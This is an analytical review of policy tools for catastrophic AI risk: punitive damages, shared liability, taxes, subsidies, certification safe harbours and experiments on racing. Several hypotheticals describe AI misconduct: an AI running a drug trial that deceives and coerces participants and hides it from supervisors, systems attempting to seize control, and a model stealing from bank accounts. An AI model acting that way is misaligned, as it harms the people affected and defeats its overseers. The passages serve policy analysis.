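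Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Weil supposes that the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. (He has also suggested sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund.)

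Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the total expected harm from the system that no court could make the company pay for. C_T is the total expected harm that a court could make it pay for, and C_P is the plaintiff's loss, so C_P / C_T is the plaintiff's share of that payable harm.

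The E terms measure how closely the small harms are related to the large risk. If precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the large risk, E_P is 1. If they would lower the large risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all payable harms. A victim of deception by an AI system would therefore usually receive more than a victim of a simple arithmetic error.

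Suppose the model in the worked example could also cause a related $1 billion accident, and that the delay would cut its probability from 20% to 10%. The developer is strictly liable and has $20 billion. Without punitive damages, the delay would reduce its expected liability by $100 million for this accident and $200 million for the larger one in the original example. The total saving of $300 million is still less than the $500 million cost of the delay.

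N, the expected harm beyond the developer's assets, is 2% of $80 billion, or $1.6 billion. The smaller accident has a 20% chance of happening, so a court must charge $8 billion per accident to collect $1.6 billion on average. The E terms cancel out because there is only one kind of smaller accident. After the delay, N and the chance of the smaller accident are both half as large, so the charge is still $8 billion.

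| The developer's expected cost | Release now | Release after the delay | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the $1 billion accident | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Assets lost in the $100 billion accident | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Punitive damages | $1.6 billion | $800 million | $800 million |
| Total | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

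The delay now costs the developer $500 million and saves it $1.1 billion, so the developer waits. Its total cost also equals the harm it can expect to do to others, which is $2.2 billion before the delay and $1.1 billion after it. A developer that expected to earn less than $1.1 billion from the model would not release it.

This works only if C_T is the harm a reasonable developer would have expected in advance. Weil defines it that way, but then suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm the system had actually done. In the example, a court that did so would charge $1.6 billion after an accident instead of $8 billion. The delay would then save the developer only $540 million, barely more than the delay costs. His clinical trial example has the same problem, because the victims collect exactly $2 billion, which is enough only if such a lawsuit was certain. The two measures would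 differ little for a system that caused many minor accidents, but a lot for one that caused few.

The law is also a serious obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the victim's loss. The participants in Weil's clinical trial would receive 200 times their losses. Weil told Filan that courts are unlikely to change these rules. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes paying, but courts did not follow them. Weil therefore puts more hope in legislatures, which could also announce the rule before any accident, in time to influence what developers decide to release.

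### How the proposal could fail

A developer might prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose a cheap filter cut the chance of the $1 billion accident from 20% to 10% but didn't reduce the risk of the $100 billion one. If courts added a fixed $8 billion in punitive damages, the filter would reduce the developer's expected liability by $900 million but the expected harm to other people by only $100 million. Weil told Filan that this kind of failure worries him.

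His formula deals with part of it. N is still $1.6 billion, but the smaller accident is now half as likely, so the charge doubles to $16 billion. The filter then saves the developer only the $100 million in compensation, which is what the filter is worth to everyone else.

But the charge cannot keep rising, because the developer has only $20 billion. If the filter cut the chance of the smaller accident to 5%, the formula would require $32 billion. The developer would pay only its $20 billion, and the filter would save it $800 million while preventing $150 million of harm. Once the chance falls below about 8.4%, the developer is judgment-proof for the small accident too. If the filter eliminated small accidents, the developer would again release without the delay. Weil acknowledges that his formula fails if a company can eliminate the payable harms.

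A catastrophe might also come without any warning. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company could insure. If there are only ten smaller accidents, punitive damages would probably not deter the most extreme risks. The worked example uses this lower ratio, so courts could charge for a harm of up to about $200 billion, which is enough for a $100 billion accident but far too little for one that killed a million people.

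Filan was concerned that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that some would be detected, either because they tried to seize control and failed or because they pursued a narrow goal without trying to hide it. He added that such accidents need not happen, as long as developers think they probably would. But he conceded that if developers can be confident that a certain kind of catastrophe would come without warning, governments will need other tools to prevent it. This seems right, and it is a large concession, because many people who worry about AI fear those catastrophes most.

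Estimating N is another problem. Weil suggests that experts list the ways in which a system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the probability that the system could do it and the probability that it would if it could. Multiplying the two probabilities by the harm and adding up the results gives a minimum, since the experts will not think of everything. Jurors would have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer made its decision, without letting the accident change their estimate. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting jurors' discretion by basing damages on a checklist of danger signs, but Weil considers the checklist arbitrary.

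The experts would disagree, perhaps enormously. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong. He also says that jurors don't need to be accurate as long as they do not err systematically in one direction.

The second reply leaves out the limit on what a company can pay. Because of that limit, even unbiased disagreement among juries weakens the deterrent. Suppose that one jury in ten believed the most alarming expert and awarded $80 billion in punitive damages, while the other nine awarded none. The average award would be $8 billion, as the formula requires. But the developer would have only $19 billion left after paying compensation, so it would pay an average of only $1.9 billion in punitive damages.

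The formula may also bring back the incentive not to look for dangers, which strict liability would otherwise reduce. N depends on what the developer knew or should have known, so an internal test that revealed a serious danger could cost the developer billions in a later case. Including what the developer *should* have known weakens this incentive, but a plaintiff would then have to prove what a test would have found if someone had run it.

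### A centrepiece or a complement

In two 2024 articles for Lawfare, a legal publication, Weil and van der Merwe and colleagues disagreed over how much of this work to leave to the courts. Van der Merwe and colleagues gave tort law a supporting role, in which it can fill the gap until there are proper safety regulations and back them up afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation.

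They had several reasons besides the size of the possible harms. Courts can take years or decades to decide a case, and most cases settle before a court has clarified the law. Some harms, such as election interference, leave nobody with an injury to sue over. Liability also influences a company only through the company's own opinion of its risks, whereas a regulation would bind it regardless. Relying on those opinions creates what they call a winner's curse, because the companies most eager to release models will tend to be the ones that think their models are safest, and some of them will be wrong.

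They still wanted to keep tort law alongside regulation. Courts can judge new dangers case by case while a regulator's rules are out of date, and companies find it harder to win over judges in fifty states than a single agency. The threat of damages gives companies another reason to obey regulations that inspectors cannot easily enforce.

Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece because it directly addresses the central problem, that developers do not bear the risks they create. A regulator has to know how dangerous a system is and which precautions are worth their cost, and Weil doubts that any agency will know this better than the developers do. He says regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but poor at making them discover new ones.

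To meet the objections about slow courts and overconfident companies, he would have legislatures set the rules in advance and require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money instead. Liability would still be necessary. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that without liability, insurance is unlikely to make companies bear their costs, since a company that owes nothing has little to insure. He rejects the American nuclear regime, which caps what operators owe, as a model for AI.

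Weil's main proposal therefore includes a rule that stops some developers from releasing models even when no one has yet been harmed, and he admits that this makes it a hybrid of liability and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues want legislatures to strengthen tort law. They and Weil still disagree about whether the government should tell developers which precautions to take. Weil is more convincing where nobody yet knows which precautions work, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to wait or to keep looking. His opponents have the better case on catastrophes that come without warning, since his own argument implies that liability would have little effect there.

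He also names harms that lawsuits could not cover. Suppose that Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn enough from it to catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that injures someone. No court would hold Meta liable for its part in the rush, and even a perfect liability rule would make only OpenAI pay. Companies endanger the public in the same way in the racing models, where one company's speed makes the others less careful.

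Neither side has changed its position much since. Weil was scheduled to speak in February 2026 on liability as the "central pillar of AI governance", according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Ramakrishnan wrote, also in 2026, that strong regulation is urgently needed.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe that it could not fully pay for, all the others would have to cover the remainder. Punitive damages, by contrast, collect more from the company at fault. He takes the idea from the funds through which American insurers pay the policyholders of an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its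 revenue.

Suppose five developers have $20 billion each, and one of them causes the $100 billion accident. All five pay $20 billion each, so the victims recover everything, but all five companies are ruined.

The developer deciding whether to delay faces the same incentive as before. Leaving aside the smaller accident, waiting saves it $200 million and costs it $500 million. But each rival would now also save $200 million if the developer waited, because the delay lowers the chance of losing $20 billion from 2% to 1%. The rivals would gain $800 million in total, so they could pay the developer the missing $300 million and still be better off.

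The scheme therefore depends on rivals watching and influencing each other. They are better placed to do so than most regulators because they understand the technology and can act quickly. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share AI control tools that they might otherwise keep private. They might also set up a joint insurer, as large American law firms have done.

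Free riding could prevent this. No single rival would pay $300 million to save $200 million, and each would prefer that the others paid. A small, reckless developer is a bigger problem. It could put up $1 billion and leave its competitors responsible for the other $99 billion. They would then have good reason to watch it closely and to keep newcomers out of the market.

Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire against customers, but he would add an explicit exemption to be sure. The racing models support agreements to delay dangerous AI systems. But companies that may lawfully agree on release dates could also delay products to keep prices high, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason was behind a delay.

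Friedman's main safeguard against moral hazard is that rivals pay nothing until the company at fault has run out of money. As the example shows, this keeps the incentive to be careful from weakening but does not strengthen it. Basing each company's share on its riskiness is supposed to help, but the measures of riskiness are computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly reflect how big a company is, so a developer that spent three more months on testing would owe just as much as before.

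Even a whole industry has limited assets. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, while the five developers in the example have $100 billion between them. If a disaster destroyed every AI company, as it does in some of the racing models, no company would be left to pay damages. Shared liability adds most when an accident would bankrupt one developer but leave its competitors in business.

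Those competitors would have to pay only if a court found the first developer liable. Before an accident, a company that discovered a rival's carelessness would have good reason to warn or report the rival. After an accident, the same company could save billions by withholding the evidence.

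## What the theory of taxes, subsidies and legal protection predicts

A court can make a developer pay only after somebody has been hurt, and only if the evidence survives. A government could act earlier by taxing risk, subsidising safe choices, or shielding developers that meet a safety standard from lawsuits. But before anything has gone wrong, it is hard to tell how dangerous a model is or what a developer's research is really for.

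### What a government could tax

A government that sets a Pigouvian tax has to choose what to tax. It can charge a power station for each ton of carbon dioxide it emits. For AI, it could tax compute, the release of new models, or their use, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). It could also have a regulator estimate how dangerous each model is and base the tax on that estimate.

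In the worked example, the developer could release its model now, with $2 billion of expected harm to others, or spend $500 million on a delay that would halve that expected harm. Suppose the developer faces no lawsuits, and each kind of tax would cost it $2 billion if it released now.

| What the government taxes | Tax if the developer releases now | Tax if it delays for testing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
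| Compute | $2 billion | Slightly more, because testing uses compute | Releases |
| Releases | $2 billion | $2 billion | Releases |
| Use | $2 billion | About $2 billion, paid later | Releases |
| Measured risk | $2 billion | $1 billion | Delays |

Only the tax on measured risk makes the delay profitable. The others discourage a developer from launching a model that would earn it less than $2 billion, so they limit how much risky work companies take on but don't make them do it more carefully. Negligence liability makes companies more careful but doesn't limit how much risky work they take on.

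In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) match possible taxes to the harms AI causes and conclude that the case is strongest for narrow taxes aimed at specific harms. Data centres' use of electricity and water is among the easiest things to tax, because utilities already meter it. Officials would still struggle to separate AI from other computing, and using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one. Virginia's legislature has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

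They consider privacy and discrimination poor candidates for any tax, because pricing a violation of someone's rights suggests that some violations are acceptable. They count catastrophic risk as an externality, but its probability and size are too speculative to price with confidence. For the dangers of very large models, they suggest taxing unusually high profits, which would collect money from the companies that gain most. As they acknowledge, this would not price any particular harm, so a developer would owe the same share of its profits whether or not it had tested for three more months.

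Such a tax could still pay for oversight, even if its rate did not match the harm. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, whereas most other bills need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster. A crude tax on compute or profits might therefore be a practical way to fund the evaluators that a tax on measured risk would need.

They also discuss tax exemptions for companies whose systems do well on public safety tests. This comes closer to taxing risk, but a company might train a model to pass the tests without making it much safer.

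### Why AI is harder to price than carbon

An AI tax would have to account for the differences between models that Weil pointed out, and perhaps also for the order in which developers build them. The first model that can plan a serious cyberattack gives criminals something they did not have before, but a fifth model with the same ability may add little. By contrast, a ton of carbon dioxide does about as much damage whether it comes from the first company to emit it or the fiftieth.

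How much risk each additional developer adds depends on which developers can cause a disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models races in which every developer can cause one and races in which only the winner can. Suppose there are five developers and each one's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If all five can cause one independently, the total risk is 41%, and the fifth developer adds 6.6 percentage points. If only the winner can, the total risk is 10% and the four losers add nothing. The correct tax on a losing developer is therefore large in the first case and zero in the second.

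Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, again separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using one. The leader adds most of the danger if it comes mainly from taking a step nobody has taken before, but followers matter more if it comes mainly from models in use. In that case, a follower that published its model's weights could do more harm than a careful leader. Neither paper measures how much of the danger the first developer adds.

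Under a flat tax on compute, the leader and a follower would pay the same amount for the same use. Charging the leader more would reflect the extra danger it poses and make finishing first less valuable, which should slow the race. But a developer could avoid the higher rate by hiding how far ahead it was, and hidden progress caused restraint to break down in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

### When developers are more optimistic than the regulator

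Even if a regulator can estimate a model's danger, the developer may disagree with the estimate. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic than society about the harm its product will do to others. The regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. In the first of two periods, the developer can release the product to everyone or test it on a limited group of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, the developer can release the product widely or withdraw it.

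The first policy is a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs, which works much like strict liability. If the developer and society agree about the risk, the tax leads the developer to make the right choice in both periods. But an optimistic developer expects a small tax bill and releases too readily, like the developer in the worked example that put the risk at 0.2% instead of 2%.

A tax on the harm that the *regulator* expects avoids part of this problem, because the developer must pay it regardless of how much harm the developer expects. In the second period, the regulator can set no tax on a product it considers beneficial and tax away all the revenue from one it considers harmful. Even the most optimistic developer would then not sell a product that the regulator considers harmful.

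The tax fails in the first period, when the developer decides how many people to test the product on. An optimistic developer values the test more because it expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release. Suppose that quadrupling the size of the test group doubles the chance of revealing the harm. Under Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, a developer that expects twice as much benefit from the information then wants four times as many test users. The optimistic developer therefore exposes too many people to a product that may be dangerous.

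The regulator could correct this by charging optimists more, but it would have to know who they were. If it asked, every developer would claim to be pessimistic in order to pay less. A single rate based on the average developer would leave the most optimistic ones testing on too many people and the least optimistic on too few.

The proposed policy has two stages. The regulator first allows a full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and otherwise limits the number of people who may take part in a test. Once the results are in, it either approves a wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants at least as large a test as the regulator does and so uses the full allowance. The policy also works when a developer could not pay for the harm, because a ban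 does not require the developer to pay anything.

Guerreiro and colleagues compare this policy with a tax that charges the same amount for every user. They note that a tax confiscating the revenue of any developer with more or fewer users than the right number would work as well as the policy. The policy's advantage over the uniform tax therefore comes from fixing the number of users, which a government could also do through the tax system.

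They also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the policy delays or blocks a product that would have done more good than harm. A regulator that is too relaxed causes the opposite problem, and a cap set too high does nothing.

The tests may reveal little about the worst dangers, because an accident with a 1% chance of happening after a full release would probably not happen during a small trial. The policy also assumes that the developer can withdraw the product, but a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should simply allow or forbid irreversible releases at the start. Their model has only one developer, so no rival can overtake it during the test.

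Some developers limit releases without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about its risks. Their economic model predicts that a developer will run such tests voluntarily when it would itself suffer from the harm, but will include too many people in them.

### Making compute cheaper or dearer

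Governments can also change the price of what developers buy. Jensen and colleagues model a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may make its system harder to keep safe. In their model, a 1% improvement in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by θ%. Two other numbers, α and β, measure how quickly safety and performance respond to extra compute.

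If the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both one half, quadrupling the compute for either safety or performance doubles what it produces, and the threshold for θ is 1. Suppose a developer's system has a 90% chance of being safe (odds of 9 to 1), and the developer quadruples its compute for both purposes because chips become cheaper. If θ is 1.5, the chance of a safe outcome falls to 86%, because the harm from better performance outweighs the extra safety work. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 93%.

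A tax on compute could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, and so could a subsidy. Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ for frontier models. Its value would be low if customers bought only products that were both capable and safe, as they might with self-driving cars, and high if each gain in capability created dangers that were harder to control.

They also consider giving cheap compute to only one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals effectively cannot compete, and the subsidised developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. The chance of disaster then approaches zero. This result assumes that the developer's only reason to hurry is competition from its rivals. The policy would also leave one company in control of the technology. A smaller subsidy can make matters worse. When performance strongly undermines safety, the best policy in their examples is often to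 subsidise nobody.

In the version of the model where only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more cautious developer works if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, but can backfire if they differ only a little. If the cautious developer instead fears a disaster more than its rival does, subsidising the reckless one is often better. A reckless developer with a comfortable lead has less reason to cut corners, and the cautious one will not cut many to catch up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer over a range of values but did not prove them, so they are weak grounds for choosing a company to support.

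### Rewarding care and punishing carelessness

The subsidies in that model go to developers whether or not they are careful. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) study rewards and punishments that depend on what developers do, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions saves money and works faster, but risks a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

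Suppose two developers are competing, and skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed. If the risk of disaster from skipping them is above 83%, developers learn to be careful without any incentive. If it is below 50%, both do better by being careless, because they reach prizes twice as fast and keep more than half of them. Between 50% and 83%, both would gain if both were careful, but carelessness spreads because a careless developer beats a careful one to the prize. Han and colleagues think outside intervention is needed only in this middle range.

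In their model, the developers themselves apply the incentives. A careful developer can punish a careless rival by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, which slows them both down. It can reward another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds up the other but slows its own progress somewhat. If the prize is large and a punishment is severe enough to stop both developers, the threat of punishment makes care spread throughout the middle range. Below 50%, though, punishment slows work that both developers would be better off doing quickly, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They find that rewards can, in several scenarios, make development safer and faster without this drawback.

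Jensen and colleagues describe this as a comparison of government taxes and subsidies. That description goes somewhat beyond the model, because a government can fine a careless company without slowing down a careful one.

The warning about over-regulation is also based only on the developers' own gains and losses. Suppose the risk of disaster is 40%. Two careless developers reach prizes twice as fast as two careful ones but keep only 60% of them, so they gain 20% more. If each lost prize also harmed outsiders by more than a quarter of the prize's value, society would be better off with the careful pair. Punishment that looks excessive in the model could therefore be justified when a disaster would hurt the public.

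### Paying for safety research

The law professor Yonathan Arbel has proposed tax credits for safety research, which competitors can use for free once it is published. A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on an approved activity.

Suppose that a safety project would cost $100 million and be worth $80 million to the developer and $50 million to its rivals. The developer would not pay for it alone. A 30% credit would cut its cost to $70 million, so the project would go ahead. (If the developer was making losses and owed no tax, the credit would work only if the government paid it in cash.)

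The developer also has a reason to relabel its other research as safety research. If it reclassified $200 million of existing capability research, it would collect another $60 million without making anything safer. If it then spent that money on building more powerful models, the credit would subsidize capability research, with the same risks as cheap compute.

A developer can relabel capability research as safety research without lying. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents and also make the model more useful to customers. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability, and that officials would find it harder to tell the two apart than to measure how much compute a developer uses. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that does not reveal what the training is for.

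Gan simulates a regulator that must decide how much compute goes to safety before it knows how well safety research works. Committing early does little harm in his simulations unless safety work also advances capability. This overlap is a bigger problem for a credit than uncertainty about whether the research will succeed.

Taxes create the opposite incentive. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may relabel AI systems as something else, or change them slightly, to escape a tax on AI. They suggest taxing a product as AI if the company advertises it as AI. Credits for research could similarly depend on whether the developer is willing to publish it. Publication would let outsiders check the work and give rivals the benefit that justified the subsidy. But this test would exclude some valuable research that may be dangerous to publish, such as research into how to defeat a model's safeguards.

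If the government awarded prizes for results, it could ignore what a project was for, but it would have to decide whether a new method had made models safer. The same measurement problem makes AI risk hard to tax.

A credit also does not determine where a developer will get the compute for extra safety research if chips are scarce. In one of Gan's simulations, which uses the same assumed scenario as his race model, customers give up about two months' worth of service over the takeoff period, and the developer uses that compute for safety, much of it early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if AI is assumed to be less dangerous.

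Whether customers should give up compute for safety depends on how much more of it they would receive once capability research was finished. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking compute from capability research would achieve the same gain in safety with less loss to customers, though a developer in a race would probably prefer to take it from almost anywhere else.

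Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the money on safety research. This would make capability research more expensive and safety research cheaper, but only if officials could distinguish the two when awarding the money.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Legal protection is a reward that costs the government no money. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, has proposed letting frontier developers apply for certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. California legislators have considered a related bill, SB 813.

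Under this safe harbour, a developer would still be liable for harm that its model caused without a user intending it. The safe harbour is therefore compatible with the state bills that Weil worked on. The boundary between misuse and unintended harm could be hard to draw. If a user tells a model to make money and the model steals from bank accounts, a certified developer would have good reason to call the theft misuse.

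The protection gives developers a reason to join only if they expect to lose lawsuits. Suppose misuse of a developer's model would cause $300 million of harm a year. Certification requires precautions that cost $50 million and prevent $100 million of the harm. Another precaution, which certification does not require, costs $60 million and prevents a further $120 million.

| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay for | Harm without a safe harbour | Harm with a safe harbour | What the developer does when offered one |
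|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300 million | $300 million | Does not join and takes no precautions |
| 30% | $300 million | $200 million | Joins and takes the required precautions |
| 100% | $80 million | $200 million | Joins and takes only the required precautions |

At 10%, the developer expects to pay $30 million in damages, so it will not spend $50 million to avoid them. At 100%, it would have taken both precautions anyway, and the safe harbour lets it drop one. In this example, the safe harbour reduces harm only if the developer expects to pay for between a sixth and a half of the harm. Courts have not settled how far developers are liable for misuse, so nobody can be sure which row is most realistic. Legal fees and the fear of a ruinous judgment might persuade a developer to join even if it expected to win most cases.

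The safe harbour weakens deterrence less for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer many times over, because the developer already ignores most of that harm. A good standard might then increase care by more than the loss of liability reduces it. Victims would still lose whatever the developer could have paid them.

A certifier could fix the problem in the bottom row by requiring the extra precaution too. Harm would then be no higher than under full liability, but certification would cost $110 million, and the developer would join only if it expected to pay for more than 37% of the harm. A stricter standard protects people better when developers join, but it also leads fewer developers to join.

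If developers choose and pay their certifiers, certifiers have a reason to be lenient, because one that requires $50 million of precautions will take clients from one that requires $110 million. The government could withdraw a lax certifier's authorisation, but officials would first have to recognise that its standard was too weak, and if they had the expertise to do that reliably, they would have less need of private certifiers.

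Lawsuits would also reveal less about whether certifiers were doing their job, because victims of misuse could no longer bring cases that might have exposed a weak standard. A legislature could allow some of those cases by withdrawing protection from reckless developers, or it could make certifiers pay part of the damages, although a small auditing firm could pay far less than a frontier developer. The government could also assign certifiers and pay them from a common fee. This would prevent developers from choosing a lenient certifier, but it would also give certifiers less reason to compete by inventing better tests.

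## What controlled experiments have found

Theories of racing and liability rest on assumptions about how people weigh costs and risks. Researchers usually test these assumptions on students or online workers, who play games for a few pounds or euros.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company racing the other to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average.

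The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

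People did not play more safely under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, although Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that they would before collecting any data. In the main analysis of 338 players, which leaves out the first round, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both caps. Before the race, players also picked one of six gambles to show how much risk they liked to take, but their picks did not predict their choices in the race.

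The prize may explain why the cap mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect to earn 103 points under the 60% cap, with a 6.7% risk of a setback, or 99 points under the 90% cap, with a 10% risk. The incentive to choose Unsafe once was therefore almost the same under both caps, although two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only 27 points each under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap.

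Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap later, after the first results had failed to match their model. Players under this cap chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That is significantly higher than under the other caps in a simple comparison, but the difference is not significant in regressions that adjust for players' backgrounds and for the links between players in the same pair. The groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of players under the 10% cap, 23% under the 60% cap and 43% under the 90% cap.

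The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. Such findings are more likely to be flukes. The table gives the coefficients from three regressions. A positive number means the factor made Unsafe more likely, and a p-value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

| Factor | Simple model | Model with interactions | Interactions and a separate baseline for each pair |
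|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last choice was Unsafe | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step of lead over the opponent | 0.065 (not significant) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player's own last choice was Unsafe | 0.007 (not significant) | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Player's first choice was Unsafe | 0.207 (p < 0.1) | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Not included |

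The best-supported result is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the simple model, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by 2.3. In the last model, which Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered as their test of risk preferences, the figure fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. That model allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play than others throughout the race, so some of the apparent reaction to the opponent's last move may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

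The evidence on race position is weaker. The model lets the effect of a lead depend on the players' previous choices, so the coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both have just chosen Safe. In that case, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so a larger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Without the player's first choice in the model, the −0.296 shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is therefore stronger than these regressions justify.

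Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the coefficients do not show cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players have done before. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one.

They also built a model in which players gradually adopt strategies that earn more. If earnings strongly influence which strategies spread, the model predicts that Unsafe play will almost disappear under the 90% cap. The best strategy under that cap is to start Safe and then copy the opponent's last move, which keeps a player half a step behind an Unsafe opponent and so out of danger. But real players chose Unsafe more than half the time, and the model fits their choices best when earnings have only a weak influence.

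Players in this game were protected if they lost, but losing would not protect a company from a catastrophe that a rival caused. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a private penalty while competing, and a severe penalty did not stop most of the unsafe choices. It does not test liability for harm to others.

### Making people pay for harm to someone else

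*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which the victims were real participants. The researchers recruited students at the University of Jena in Germany, who first earned their stake by adding up numbers. They then put 180 of the students in pairs. In each pair, the injurer had 40 points, worth about €6.70, and the victim had 30 points in some sessions and 50 in others.

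In each of five periods, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the victim everything. The injurer could cut the chance to 1% by paying 1 point. In some sessions, injurers were strictly liable, up to the points they had left. In others, they were liable only for negligence, which meant not having paid for the precaution in the period of the accident. In the rest, they were not liable. The students played the five periods twice, with new partners the second time.

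| Rule | Precautions taken when the victim had 30 points | Precautions taken when the victim had 50 points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 70% |

An injurer who cared only about money would never take the precaution without liability and would always take it under either liability rule. Both rules made the students significantly more careful, but the effect was much smaller than this prediction. The difference between the rules was not significant.

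*An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) had found a difference between negligence and strict liability. According to Angelova and colleagues, its participants chose from a range of care levels over 35 periods and paid for accidents that hurt no real person. Under negligence, participants kept steadily to the required standard if it was at or not far above the best level of care. Under strict liability, they took too much care in early periods and too little in later ones. A clear standard may have been easier to follow than a calculation of expected losses, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show whether this explains the disagreement.

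When the victim had 50 points, the injurer could never pay the full damages, but this made no significant difference to care under either liability rule. Theory predicted no difference, so the result does not show that the judgment-proof problem is unimportant. Every injurer had at least 35 points, enough to make the precaution worth its cost of 1 point under both rules. Under strict liability, it was worth taking for anyone who stood to lose more than 25 points, because it reduced the chance of an accident by four percentage points. Under negligence, the threshold was 20 points, because taking the precaution removed all liability.

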